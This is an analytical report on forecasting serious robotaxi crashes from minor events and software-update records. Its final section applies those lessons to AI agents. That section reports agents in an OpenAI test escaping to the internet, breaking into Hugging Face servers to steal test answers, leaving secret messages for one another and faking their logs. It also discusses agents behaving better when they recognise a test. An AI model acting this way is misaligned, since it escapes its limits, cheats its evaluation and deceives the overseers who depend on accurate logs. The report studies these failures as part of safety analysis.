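Human error also affects the Robotaxi record. In five crashes, three of them since January 22, a remote operator was driving the car. In four, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, so a researcher who didn't read the narratives would blame the software for the collisions. The software had still failed in most of these cases, because it needed a person to drive. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports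 from Waymo and Zoox.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened a review of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The review concerns the car's design and certification, not its crash record.

A petition that NHTSA is considering may be a more relevant warning. It alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis and Cybercabs speed through active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. If the allegation is correct, the SIF potential is high, as it was when a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

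## Whether the worst failures are new or larger versions of minor ones

The familiar-error hypothesis is that a serious crash repeats an error the system has made before, but at a higher speed or with a person in the way. For example, when a Tesla speeds through a school zone, the same error could cause a serious crash if a child were in the road. Another possibility, the novelty hypothesis, is that a serious crash comes from a combination of circumstances the system had not met, so no minor event shares its mechanism. Cruise's October 2023 crash, in which the car dragged a person, illustrates this hypothesis. It was harder to foresee because no known earlier event involved a person under the car.

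A company can find the causes of most of its future serious crashes in its records of disengagements and minor collisions if the same errors lead to both, but it could study every one of those records and still get no warning if serious crashes come from new kinds of errors.

### Earlier events in the serious cases

The serious cases at Uber, Cruise and Tesla don't all point the same way:

| Case | Mechanism | Earlier low-severity event with the same mechanism | Whether the company had acted on it |
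|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe, software | Each change of classification erased the pedestrian's path history | None confirmed; a collision with a bent bollard is a possible match | Unknown |
| Uber in Tempe, operator | The only operator was not watching the road | 18 known violations of the phone policy | Partly: it dismissed or retrained the 18 but rarely checked its cameras |
| Cruise, October 2023 | The software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and pulled over | None public | No known event to act on |
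| Tesla, crossing trucks | Neither Autopilot nor the driver responded to a truck crossing the road | None public before the first death, in 2016 | After that death, it made warnings come sooner but did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads |
| Tesla, emergency vehicles | Neither Autopilot nor the driver responded in time to a stopped vehicle | A crash without injuries in Culver City, January 2018 | Not effectively: 15 similar crashes followed by January 2022 |

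After 2016, deaths in crashes with crossing trucks were no longer a new kind of failure. NHTSA describes another in July 2023, when a Model Y hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. An attentive driver would have had time to avoid it. Six years earlier, the NTSB had recommended restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. In 2021 its chair complained that Tesla had still not responded, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021). IndustryWeek's *US officials slam Tesla over inaction on safety upgrades* reports that the other five carmakers that received the recommendations had all replied.

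That restriction would not have prevented the crashes into emergency vehicles. All 16 in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla intended drivers to use Autopilot. Collision warnings sounded in most and automatic braking intervened in about half, so the cars often detected the obstacle, but too late. By October 2021, NHTSA was asking Tesla about software updates meant to improve detection of emergency lights in the dark, and at least one of the 16 crashes happened after that.

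The Tempe crash partly fits both hypotheses. Uber's cars routinely encountered jaywalkers, and some operators were known to use their phones, but the full combination that killed Elaine Herzberg may never have occurred before. At Cruise, pulling over after a collision was normal behaviour, and only the person under the car was new. A company that searches its records for a whole crash may therefore find nothing. Searching for each part separately produces many matches, but many are false alarms because most of those parts never combine into a crash.

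### Failures without a fault

According to the NTSB, Uber's system recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip. Cruise's consultants found no hardware or software failure in its car. Koopman takes the Cruise finding as a reason to look beyond defects to "functional insufficiencies", a term from the safety standard ISO 21448.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies in a system's specification or performance. A count of malfunctions would miss both gaps in the specification, such as having no rule for a person trapped under the car, and limits on performance, such as a camera that can't see through glare.

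The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that the priority is to find the unknown hazardous scenarios so that engineers can deal with them. ISO (2021), a draft of the standard, calls these "Area 3" and has a separate chapter on evaluating the remaining risk from them.

These categories help distinguish a new failure from a neglected one. After the 2016 death, a truck crossing in front of Autopilot was a known hazard, so the later deaths are poor evidence that the worst failures are new. A scenario can also stay unknown because people refuse to take it seriously. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car should have tracked the pedestrian through the first impact.

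### The heavy-tail argument

Nobody can directly count the hazards that remain unknown. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that there may be too many to find and fix one at a time as they cause failures during driving. In a heavy-tailed distribution, there are so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk is large, even though each is very unlikely.

Two invented fleets show why this matters. Both start with 10 dangerous failures per million miles, and both companies permanently fix each kind of failure the first time it happens:

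| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Failures per million miles at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Failures per million miles after 5 million miles | 0.07 | 9.995 |

The last row comes from adding up the hazards that the fleet is likely to have missed so far:

remaining failure rate = sum over all hazards of λ × e^(−λ × n)

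Here λ is a hazard's rate per mile, n is the number of miles driven, and e^(−λ × n) is the probability that the fleet has not yet encountered that hazard. The first company has almost solved its problem, while the second is hardly any safer after about 50 fixes.

The same model shows when a serious crash is likely to have a precursor. If nobody fixes anything, the expected number of earlier harmless events with the same mechanism is:

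λ × n × probability that the event is harmless

If most events are harmless, a serious crash after 5 million miles would have nearly five precursors in the first fleet. In the second fleet, only about one serious crash in 2,000 would have any. The novelty hypothesis therefore follows from the heavy tail if each rare hazard has a separate mechanism. If one software error causes thousands of these hazards, the fleet will encounter it often, and a single fix may remove them all.

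Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, trace the problem to the rarity of dangerous events and the enormous number of ways driving situations can differ. Twenty features, each present or absent, such as rain or a parked van, allow more than a million combinations. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives an example that combines ordinary things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and proceed when the way is clear, even if a person is resting a hand on the sign, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it.

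Waymo's record is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. Its injury-crash rate on city streets is 82% below the human benchmark, despite rare hazards. But Waymo's cars get help from remote staff, which Koopman considers essential for handling unfamiliar situations. Waymo's record on deaths is also still too short to settle the question.

Another test is whether failures repeat. In the second invented fleet, nearly all of the first 50 failures would be of different kinds. Of the seven kinds of failure behind Waymo's recalls, four happened more than once, which suggests that many of Waymo's hazards are not extremely rare. But recalls are a biased sample, because repeated failures are more likely to attract a regulator's attention.

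### Why learned software might fail in new ways

Much of an automated car's software learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. Koopman uses "edge case" for anything missing or under-represented in those examples, even if it is common on the road. An edge case can lie between familiar conditions, such as a damp road when the examples cover only dry and wet ones, or far outside them, such as a frozen road.

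Learned software also tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, which can remove the minor events that might have served as a warning. When the software's confidence is low, the car may slow down or ask for remote help, and either response leaves a record. But if the software misclassifies an object with high confidence, the car drives on as normal, and nobody learns of the error if nothing is in the way.

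The same error can repeat across a whole fleet. Two Waymos hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other, whereas one person misjudging the pickup would not make other drivers more likely to do so. When a whole fleet shares a fault, even a rare failure can happen often. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) calls the October crash a "singular incident", but estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years to cover even 10 million. At Waymo's pace from April to June 2026, about 3.9 million miles a week, a fleet with that fault would have such a collision every two and a half weeks to six months.

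Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles. By its own estimate, it should have expected at most about 0.5 such collisions over that distance, so having none on record is unsurprising. Milder versions of the same error could have been much more common.

Shared software can help a company find faults sooner, because any car may show the error in a mild form, and the company can then fix every car with one update. But this works only if the failures happen one at a time. A power cut or a flood can put hundreds of cars in the same unfamiliar situation at once, and Koopman warns that companies need enough remote staff to handle them all. A shared fault can also stay hidden for a while. Cruise introduced the error that caused its 2023 bus collision in a software release ten weeks earlier, and the error caused no other collisions.

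### Finding the mild form first

Learned errors often appear in mild forms. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had not included rain or construction zones. On the road, such a system would probably fail to detect many people standing safely on the pavement before it hit a construction worker. An engineer could find the error without a collision by comparing the system's detections with the recorded video. This is good evidence that failures caused by unfamiliar inputs can have milder precursors.

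Koopman notes that retraining may not fix an error after it is found, and cites Waymo's continued trouble with school buses. He speculates that errors are harder to remove from software trained as a single system, from sensor data to driving decisions.

Simulation can search for dangerous situations that a fleet has not yet met. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) starts with a continuous measure of safety, f(X), where X describes the traffic conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles. This could be the shortest time-to-collision during a simulated drive. The aim is to estimate:

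p = P(f(X) ≤ γ)

This is the probability that safety falls to or below a chosen threshold, γ. If that probability is one in a million, ordinary random simulation would need about 100 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of its value. Rare-event methods can need far fewer because they simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correct the estimate for this. The paper recommends a continuous measure of safety over a test of whether the car obeyed every rule, because running a red light may be the best way to escape an out-of-control truck.

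Such a search covers only the conditions somebody has included in the simulator. After the October crash, Cruise took about three weeks to review its past driving data and simulate comparable situations. It could evidently have run these simulations before the crash, but only if somebody had thought to include a person on the ground.

Grading minor events by their potential to cause serious injury or fatality (SIF) takes less work than simulation and can start from a single event. Koopman argues for doing it because "getting lucky doesn't scale," meaning that a fleet can't count on luck to keep preventing serious harm as it drives more miles.

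### Why a missing precursor proves little

Investigators examine serious crashes in far more detail than minor ones. The NTSB investigates only a limited number of highway incidents (Consumer Reports, 2019), and most minor collisions are not among them. It did investigate the Culver City crash, in which no one was injured, and that is a large part of why outsiders know how the crash happened.

Uber's procedures made mild versions of the Tempe error especially easy to miss. The NTSB reports that Uber expected operators to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. Operators could flag odd behaviour on a tablet, but while the car was moving, the tablet showed only the route and the car's progress. If the software repeatedly changed its classification of a jaywalker who then got safely across, the operator had little reason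 to notice.

Cruise held many more relevant reports than were public. NHTSA opened its pedestrian inquiry on the basis of four incidents, but Cruise later identified 2,759 reports about avoiding pedestrians or about the cars' behaviour after a collision (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five a collision with one, and three an injury. Some of the three injuries may have involved supervised cars, since the October crash was the first in Cruise's driverless record. NHTSA doesn't break down the reports by mechanism, so they could include several precursors of the dragging or none.

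An empty cell in the table is weak evidence that a failure is new. Suppose a fault causes three harmless events before a serious crash, and each has an independent 10% chance of entering the record in enough detail for someone to recognise it. The chance that none does is 0.9³, or 73%, so the failure would usually look new even though the same fault had caused earlier events.

Hindsight creates the opposite bias. Uber's bollard collision, for example, attracts attention mainly because of the death that followed.

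Even without these biases, the table has too few cases to show how often serious crashes have precursors. If we count Tempe's phone violations and Culver City as precursors, two of the four cases had one. That result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 93% if the four were a random sample, but they are famous cases. Still, the claim that harmless crashes never warn of deadly ones can be refuted by one clear example, and Culver City is one. We would need to search Cruise's logs before we could use its crash to refute the familiar-error hypothesis.

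## How software updates break the continuity of safety records

When a company fixes a fault, it replaces the software that produced its safety record. Waymo therefore accumulated its 271.3 million driverless miles on a series of software versions, and an update can change how often the cars make errors and which errors they make. Cruise introduced the error behind its 2023 bus collision in an update, so no record from the previous version could have revealed it.

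### Pooling, restarting and discounting

The simplest approach is to pool the miles from all software releases, as Waymo does when it compares its cars with human drivers. Waymo argues that splitting the record by release would leave too little data in each part, and that researchers often group several manufacturers' versions of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking. This is a good defence of pooling for estimating how many crashes Waymo's cars have avoided so far, but a weak one for judging whether the current version is safe. For that, Waymo points to its approval process instead.

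The opposite approach is to restart the count with every release. Standard statistical methods require this because they assume the system and its surroundings stay the same. But Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022) that repeating a long road test after every change would be unaffordable. Restarting the count would also discard useful evidence, since most of the software may be unchanged.

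A compromise is to discount the old miles, for example by counting each as half a new one. Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million miles on an old version and 5 million on a new one, with no serious crash on either. The rule of three gives these upper bounds on the new version's serious-crash rate:

| Treatment of the old miles | Miles counted (millions) | Upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|
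| Pool them | 55 | 0.055 |
| Count each as half a mile | 30 | 0.10 |
| Count each as a tenth of a mile | 10 | 0.30 |
| Restart | 5 | 0.60 |

Waymo's human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.21 per million miles. Pooling the old and new versions' miles puts the new version well below that benchmark, but counting only the new version's miles leaves open a rate almost three times the benchmark. The new version passes only if each old mile counts for at least 19% of a new one, and the crash record doesn't show whether it should.

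The pooled figure depends on an assumption about the update. With no crashes on either version, the data require only that:

50 × old rate + 5 × new rate ≤ 3

If the two versions have the same crash rate, that rate can't exceed 0.055, and the same limit applies to the new version if it is safer than the old one. But if the old version's rate was zero, the new version's could be as high as 0.60. Pooling therefore gives a valid bound on the new version only if the update didn't make the cars more dangerous.

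Discounting miles driven on older software does not solve this problem, because it treats all those miles as equally doubtful. It may be that 99 updates in 100 do no harm and one makes serious crashes ten times as common, and no single discount describes that risk well.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A better approach is to state how confident one is that the update did not make the system less safe, then calculate what safety claim the miles driven before the update can support. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does this with conservative Bayesian inference.

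Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible crash rate and revises those probabilities as the miles accumulate. When there are few or no crashes, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which analysts often choose for mathematical convenience. In the conservative version, the assessor only has to make a limited statement they can defend, and then uses the set of starting probabilities consistent with that statement that gives the least confidence in the car.

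In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate, where clean miles take longest to rule it out. The calculation for 69 million miles without a death is:

1. The starting odds that the car is safe are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1.
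2. A car at a hundredth of the human rate has a 99% chance of driving that far without a death. A car at the human rate has a 47% chance.
3. The clean record multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.47, or about 2.1.
4. The odds become 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock's method, which does not use earlier evidence about the car, requires 275 million miles for the same claim. But an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million, so the reduction in miles comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence.

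That belief is hard to justify. A fleet with a hundredth of the human death rate would be expected to have about 0.03 deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, and the chance of that at such a low rate is less than 1 in 2,000. Other drivers seem to have caused both, but excluding such crashes would mean excluding them from the human benchmark too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, separate from the learned software and easier to verify, could justify strong initial confidence, but such a system would do little to stop a speeding SUV from hitting a stationary car.

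For an update, the assessor must also state how likely it is that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs this many to support the same claim:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

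Analysts can correctly pool miles from before and after an update if they are certain that it didn't make the system less safe. Even a 1% doubt makes the old miles much weaker evidence, because they can't rule out the worst case, in which the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver.

The 80% case requires more driving than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the old version's calculation started with 90% confidence in its design, whereas the assessor assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with direct evidence about the new design should add it to the calculation.

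Under these assumptions, a very long clean record on the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one, because the safer the old version looks, the more weight the calculation gives to the possibility that the update made things worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove this effect with a stronger assumption, that the update is probably harmless however safe the old version was. This is reasonable if, for example, engineers add an independent safety monitor without changing the old system, but it is harder to defend if they retrain the driving software.

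Under the stronger assumption, clean miles on the old version always raise confidence in the new one, but until the new version has driven, that confidence can't exceed confidence in the update. If confidence in the update is 90% and the target serious-crash rate is a hundredth of the human benchmark, the invented fleet's 5 million clean miles on the new version would raise confidence that its serious-crash rate is below the benchmark to at most about 96%. For deaths, the same miles would raise confidence only from 90% to about 90.5%, because even a car as dangerous as a human driver would probably cover 5 million miles without a death.

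Confidence of 99% in an update is also hard to justify. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 updates without a harmful one to show that fewer than 1% do harm. It would also need to know that each of the 300 was harmless, which is the problem it started with. A falling crash rate can't establish that because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, an improving trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. A forecast based on the trend would miss a harmful update until the next failure.

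### How Waymo approves a release

Companies therefore need evidence about an update before it has driven many miles. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review each release candidate. Several of them address regressions, meaning things that the new version does worse than the old one:

- Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, and compares the candidate's performance with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver.
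- It predicts the candidate's collision rate at each level of severity, using actual collisions and simulated outcomes of near-collisions, and checks for any deterioration from earlier releases.
- It tests scenarios with a high potential for injury and tracks how quickly it discovers new ones.
- It grades software bugs by the worst harm they could plausibly cause.

A committee of senior staff makes a recommendation on a software release, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board also sets how quickly the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles between cities. Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, say a single event has sometimes blocked or restricted a deployment.

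This process is sensible, and grading bugs by their worst plausible harm is close to grading minor events by SIF potential. But Waymo doesn't publish the pass marks, so outsiders can't use an approval to estimate the probability that an update is harmless. The review also uses data from earlier versions that Waymo considers still relevant, so Waymo itself decides how far to discount old evidence.

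Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. If the September 2025 release that led cars to pass stopped school buses went through this review, the review missed a serious regression, even though one of its twelve criteria covers traffic rules. One miss doesn't show the process is poor, especially since Waymo hasn't published how many releases passed without trouble.

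A staged rollout limits the harm from such a miss. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose expanding a new system's use as evidence of safe operation builds up, so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage. But early stages are too small to test for serious crashes. A version needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show a serious-crash rate below Waymo's human benchmark. At the fleet's pace in the second quarter of 2026, driving that far would take less than four weeks with every car, but about 37 weeks with a tenth of them.

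### Version histories outside the company

Outsiders can rarely match a crash to a software version. Waymo's downloadable data include the date of each crash and the mileage in each city, but no breakdown by release. Recall filings give dates for a few updates, but during a rollout the fleet runs two versions at once. For example, a crash that happened while Waymo was distributing its fix for gates and chains could have involved either version. Tesla redacts the software version from its federal crash reports.

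Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to records that count failures without distinguishing their types. They find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an analyst tries to use them conservatively. In one of their examples, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If an update changed this to no false alarms and four missed hazards, a record of total errors would show no change.

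Tesla made a much larger change in early 2024, when version 12 of FSD replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained on video. The public data don't allow a fair comparison of the two designs. The FSD Beta crashes that NHTSA reviewed all happened before the change, and the agency's later inquiry into traffic violations relies partly on owners' complaints. Neither source includes the miles driven on each version.

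Waymo's biggest recent break in continuity came from a hardware change. On February 12, 2026, it announced that its sixth-generation system had begun driving without a human at the wheel, according to eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* (2026). Electrek reports that the new system has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars (laser sensors) instead of five. It first appeared in a new vehicle, the Ojai, which carried employees for months before Waymo invited selected members of the public to ride.

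Waymo emphasises continuity in the title *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) and presents the new system as the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2026), although its cars drove almost all of those miles with older hardware. Some of that experience should carry over, because the system still combines cameras, lidar and radar, and Waymo says the new cameras outperform the old ones. But different sensors can miss different things, and a vehicle of a different weight and shape can cause different injuries in the same collision.

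Favarò and colleagues say that new sensors or a new vehicle can prompt extra reviews at Waymo. In July 2026, Waymo was still testing the sixth-generation system in the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board (Waymo, 2026). It has not published crash rates by hardware generation, so outsiders can't tell whether the new hardware made the cars safer.

### Minor events after an update

Minor events are most useful just after an update, because they happen often enough to reveal a regression quickly. Suppose an update doubles the rate of every kind of Waymo crash. For slight collisions, this table uses the 2021–2024 rate of those that the insurance institute's researchers judged too minor to report to the police. The other rates come from Waymo's data through June 2026.

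| Type of crash | Expected in 5 million miles, old rate | Expected if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Slight collision | 31 | 62 |
| Any injury | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.06 | 0.11 |

At the old rate, 62 slight collisions would almost never happen by chance. Seven or more injury crashes would happen by chance about one time in 18, so they would be a much weaker warning. Serious crashes would provide almost no warning, because even at the doubled rate there would be a 90% chance of having none.

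A staged rollout allows a fairer comparison of the old and new versions if the company installs the new one on randomly chosen cars in each city, because both groups of cars then drive in the same weather, traffic and roadworks. If the groups have different rates of minor collisions, that is good evidence that the two versions drive differently.

It is weaker evidence of a difference in serious crashes, because the same update may have changed the ratio between the two. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, produced such a change in simulation. They trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions along the way. They then tested each on 2,400 simulated trips, with and without a separate safety monitor that used lidar to brake before a collision. These are the results for two of the versions in heavy vehicle traffic:

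| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The extra training cut crashes by 26% when the network drove alone, but raised them by 18% when the monitor was on. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so the monitor missed a larger share of the remaining errors. The simulated cars crashed far too often for these figures to apply to a real fleet, but the result shows that extra training can increase crashes in a monitored system.

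On a real road, a crash the monitor prevented would be recorded as a near-miss or a hard stop. In the simulation, these events fell by 41% while crashes rose. An engineer who relied on the earlier version's ratio of near-misses to crashes would have concluded that the update made the car much safer.

If minor events rise after an update, the company therefore has good reason to pause the rollout and look for the cause, but if they don't, that is poor evidence that serious crashes haven't become more common. The company also has to count the right events. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault, so comparing minor collisions would have missed it. Counting how often the cars passed stopped buses could have revealed it within days.

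## What carries over to general-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan its own steps and acts through software tools, for example by running code, sending email or changing a database. Agents make many small errors and have so far caused few disasters, so their developers face much the same problem as robotaxi companies in predicting serious failures from minor ones.

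In the best-known serious case, in June and July 2026, agents in an internal test at OpenAI exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents also left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

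### Published comparisons with driving

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued that driving software and language models should fail in similar ways because both make statistical guesses from their training data. A car may behave differently on the same road when the sun moves, and a language model may answer differently when a user reorders the words in a request. Cummings also expected both to become outdated as the world changes, and warned about failures in the surrounding system, such as when 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their remote staff and caused a traffic jam.

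Her evidence is almost entirely about cars, and some of it is out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but the insurance institute's later study found no such excess for Waymo. She also contrasted a chatbot that produces nonsense with a car that can kill, which understates what a language model can do with tools. Her five lessons are good reasons to expect surprises from agents, but none of them is about whether minor failures predict serious ones.

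Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, try to transfer the statistics. They reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported the most, 224, but had the lowest rate, about one every 12,000 miles, while Zoox's 58 amounted to one every 1,700 miles. They then estimated each company's monthly trend, allowing for the fact that disengagements tend to cluster. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, but Waymo's 2% fall could have been due to chance.

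The researchers propose the same analysis for AI agents, with unsafe actions or escapes from a test environment in place of disengagements. They haven't carried it out because no public data set records both agents' failures and how much the agents were used. They also warn against pooling disengagements with collisions without a model of severity. The same warning would apply to pooling an agent's harmless errors with its harmful ones.

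*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows why incident counts need to be compared with use. California's count of automated-vehicle incidents was flat from December 2020 to November 2024, but the rate per mile fell because the fleets drove more. According to the paper, no other area of AI has both mandatory incident reporting and data on how much the systems are used.

### Five conditions, one by one

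The methods used for cars depend on five conditions that agents mostly don't meet:

| In driving | Counterpart for agents | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Tasks, hours of work or tool calls (single uses of a tool) | Companies can log these, but no public record matches them to failures |
| Delta-V and injury grades | Money lost, data exposed, systems damaged, and whether anyone can undo the harm | No agreed scale |
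| Human drivers' crash rates | Error rates of people doing the same work with the same access | No equivalent of police crash reports |
| Compulsory crash reports | Incident reports under new state laws | Yes, but almost only for severe harm |
| One task in a mapped area | Whatever each user asks for | No |

The unit of exposure is hard to choose for agents. If two agents each make one dangerous error per 100 tasks, but one needs 10 tool calls per task and the other needs 100, the second looks ten times as safe when errors are counted per tool call. Counting errors per hour can also mislead, because an agent that becomes twice as fast but makes the same number of errors per task will make twice as many per hour. Counting errors per task avoids both problems, but only if the tasks are comparable.

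Lists of incidents without exposure data can mislead badly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues publicly disclosed failures and weaknesses of AI agents. In its main sample of 336 cases, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those with assistants, which act much less independently. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant cases were weaknesses that researchers had reported responsibly or demonstrated, and such cases hardly ever involve harm. In the full catalogue, after adjusting for how each case came to light, the figures are 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants.

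Without a human benchmark, even a well-measured failure rate can't show whether an agent is safer than the employee it replaces.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of incident, and New York's law uses nearly the same words:

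- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

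The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Deception counts only if it shows that such a risk has materially increased.

A robotaxi operator generally has to report a collision that causes more than $1,000 of damage. An AI agent could apparently destroy property worth hundreds of millions of dollars without triggering a mandatory report, as long as it injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer.

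Of the four rules, only the deception rule can cover a precursor that causes no harm. It also seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in best, since the agents faked their logs. But a California emergency-services official told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did, and those didn't require reports under the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

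A broader rule might have given the state some warning. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and that its agents hijacked a German website the same month. New York's legislature passed a broader rule in 2025, but lawmakers replaced it with the narrower definition before the law took effect. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original rule covered a model acting without a user's request and critical failures of a company's controls, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This is close to grading events by SIF potential, because it depends on whether an event is evidence of future risk.

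Even the reports that companies file will be of limited use to researchers. New York requires only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2028, will contain only anonymised totals. Outsiders therefore won't be able to read the narratives and judge each event, the way the insurance institute did with robotaxi crashes. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, that California will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

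California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which the company lost control of its models (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). If the allegation is correct, voluntary disclosure has omitted most such incidents. Whether 80 incidents is a high rate depends on how many tasks the agents performed.

### Unlimited harm, changing tasks and hidden failures

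A car crash can hurt only the people within reach of the vehicles. An agent's error has no such physical limit, because it can spread through a network or repeat in thousands of copies at once. Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. They estimate risk as:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

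The average is the difficult part. In this invented example, an agent has three kinds of failure:

| Loss per failure | Failures per million tasks | Expected loss per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | 10 | $1 million |
| $1 billion | 0.1 | $100 million |

The rarest failure accounts for 99% of the expected loss but has a 90% chance of not happening at all in a million tasks. A company that estimated its risk from the other 1,010 failures would underestimate it by a factor of about 90. Robotaxi analysts have the same difficulty with deaths, but they can use records from a century of human driving to estimate how likely each type of crash is to be serious, whereas nobody has such records for agents.

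The ratio of minor to serious failures is less stable when an agent's tasks change. An agent that mostly drafts letters may make a thousand harmless errors for every serious one, but far fewer per serious error once a customer connects it to a payment system. Its developer may not know about the change. Pan and colleagues also give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician then follows. Each part may seem to work, and the error appears only when they are used together.

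Agents may also behave differently when someone is watching. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one task in 1,000 during normal use, but in only one in 100,000 when it recognises a test. A million test runs would produce about ten failures and a fairly precise estimate that was 100 times too low. More testing of the same kind would not correct it. The faked logs at OpenAI show that an agent can itself corrupt the evidence a forecast depends on, whereas at Cruise, people left the dragging out of the crash reports. The logs don't prove that those agents behaved better under observation.

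### The case for rerunning agents

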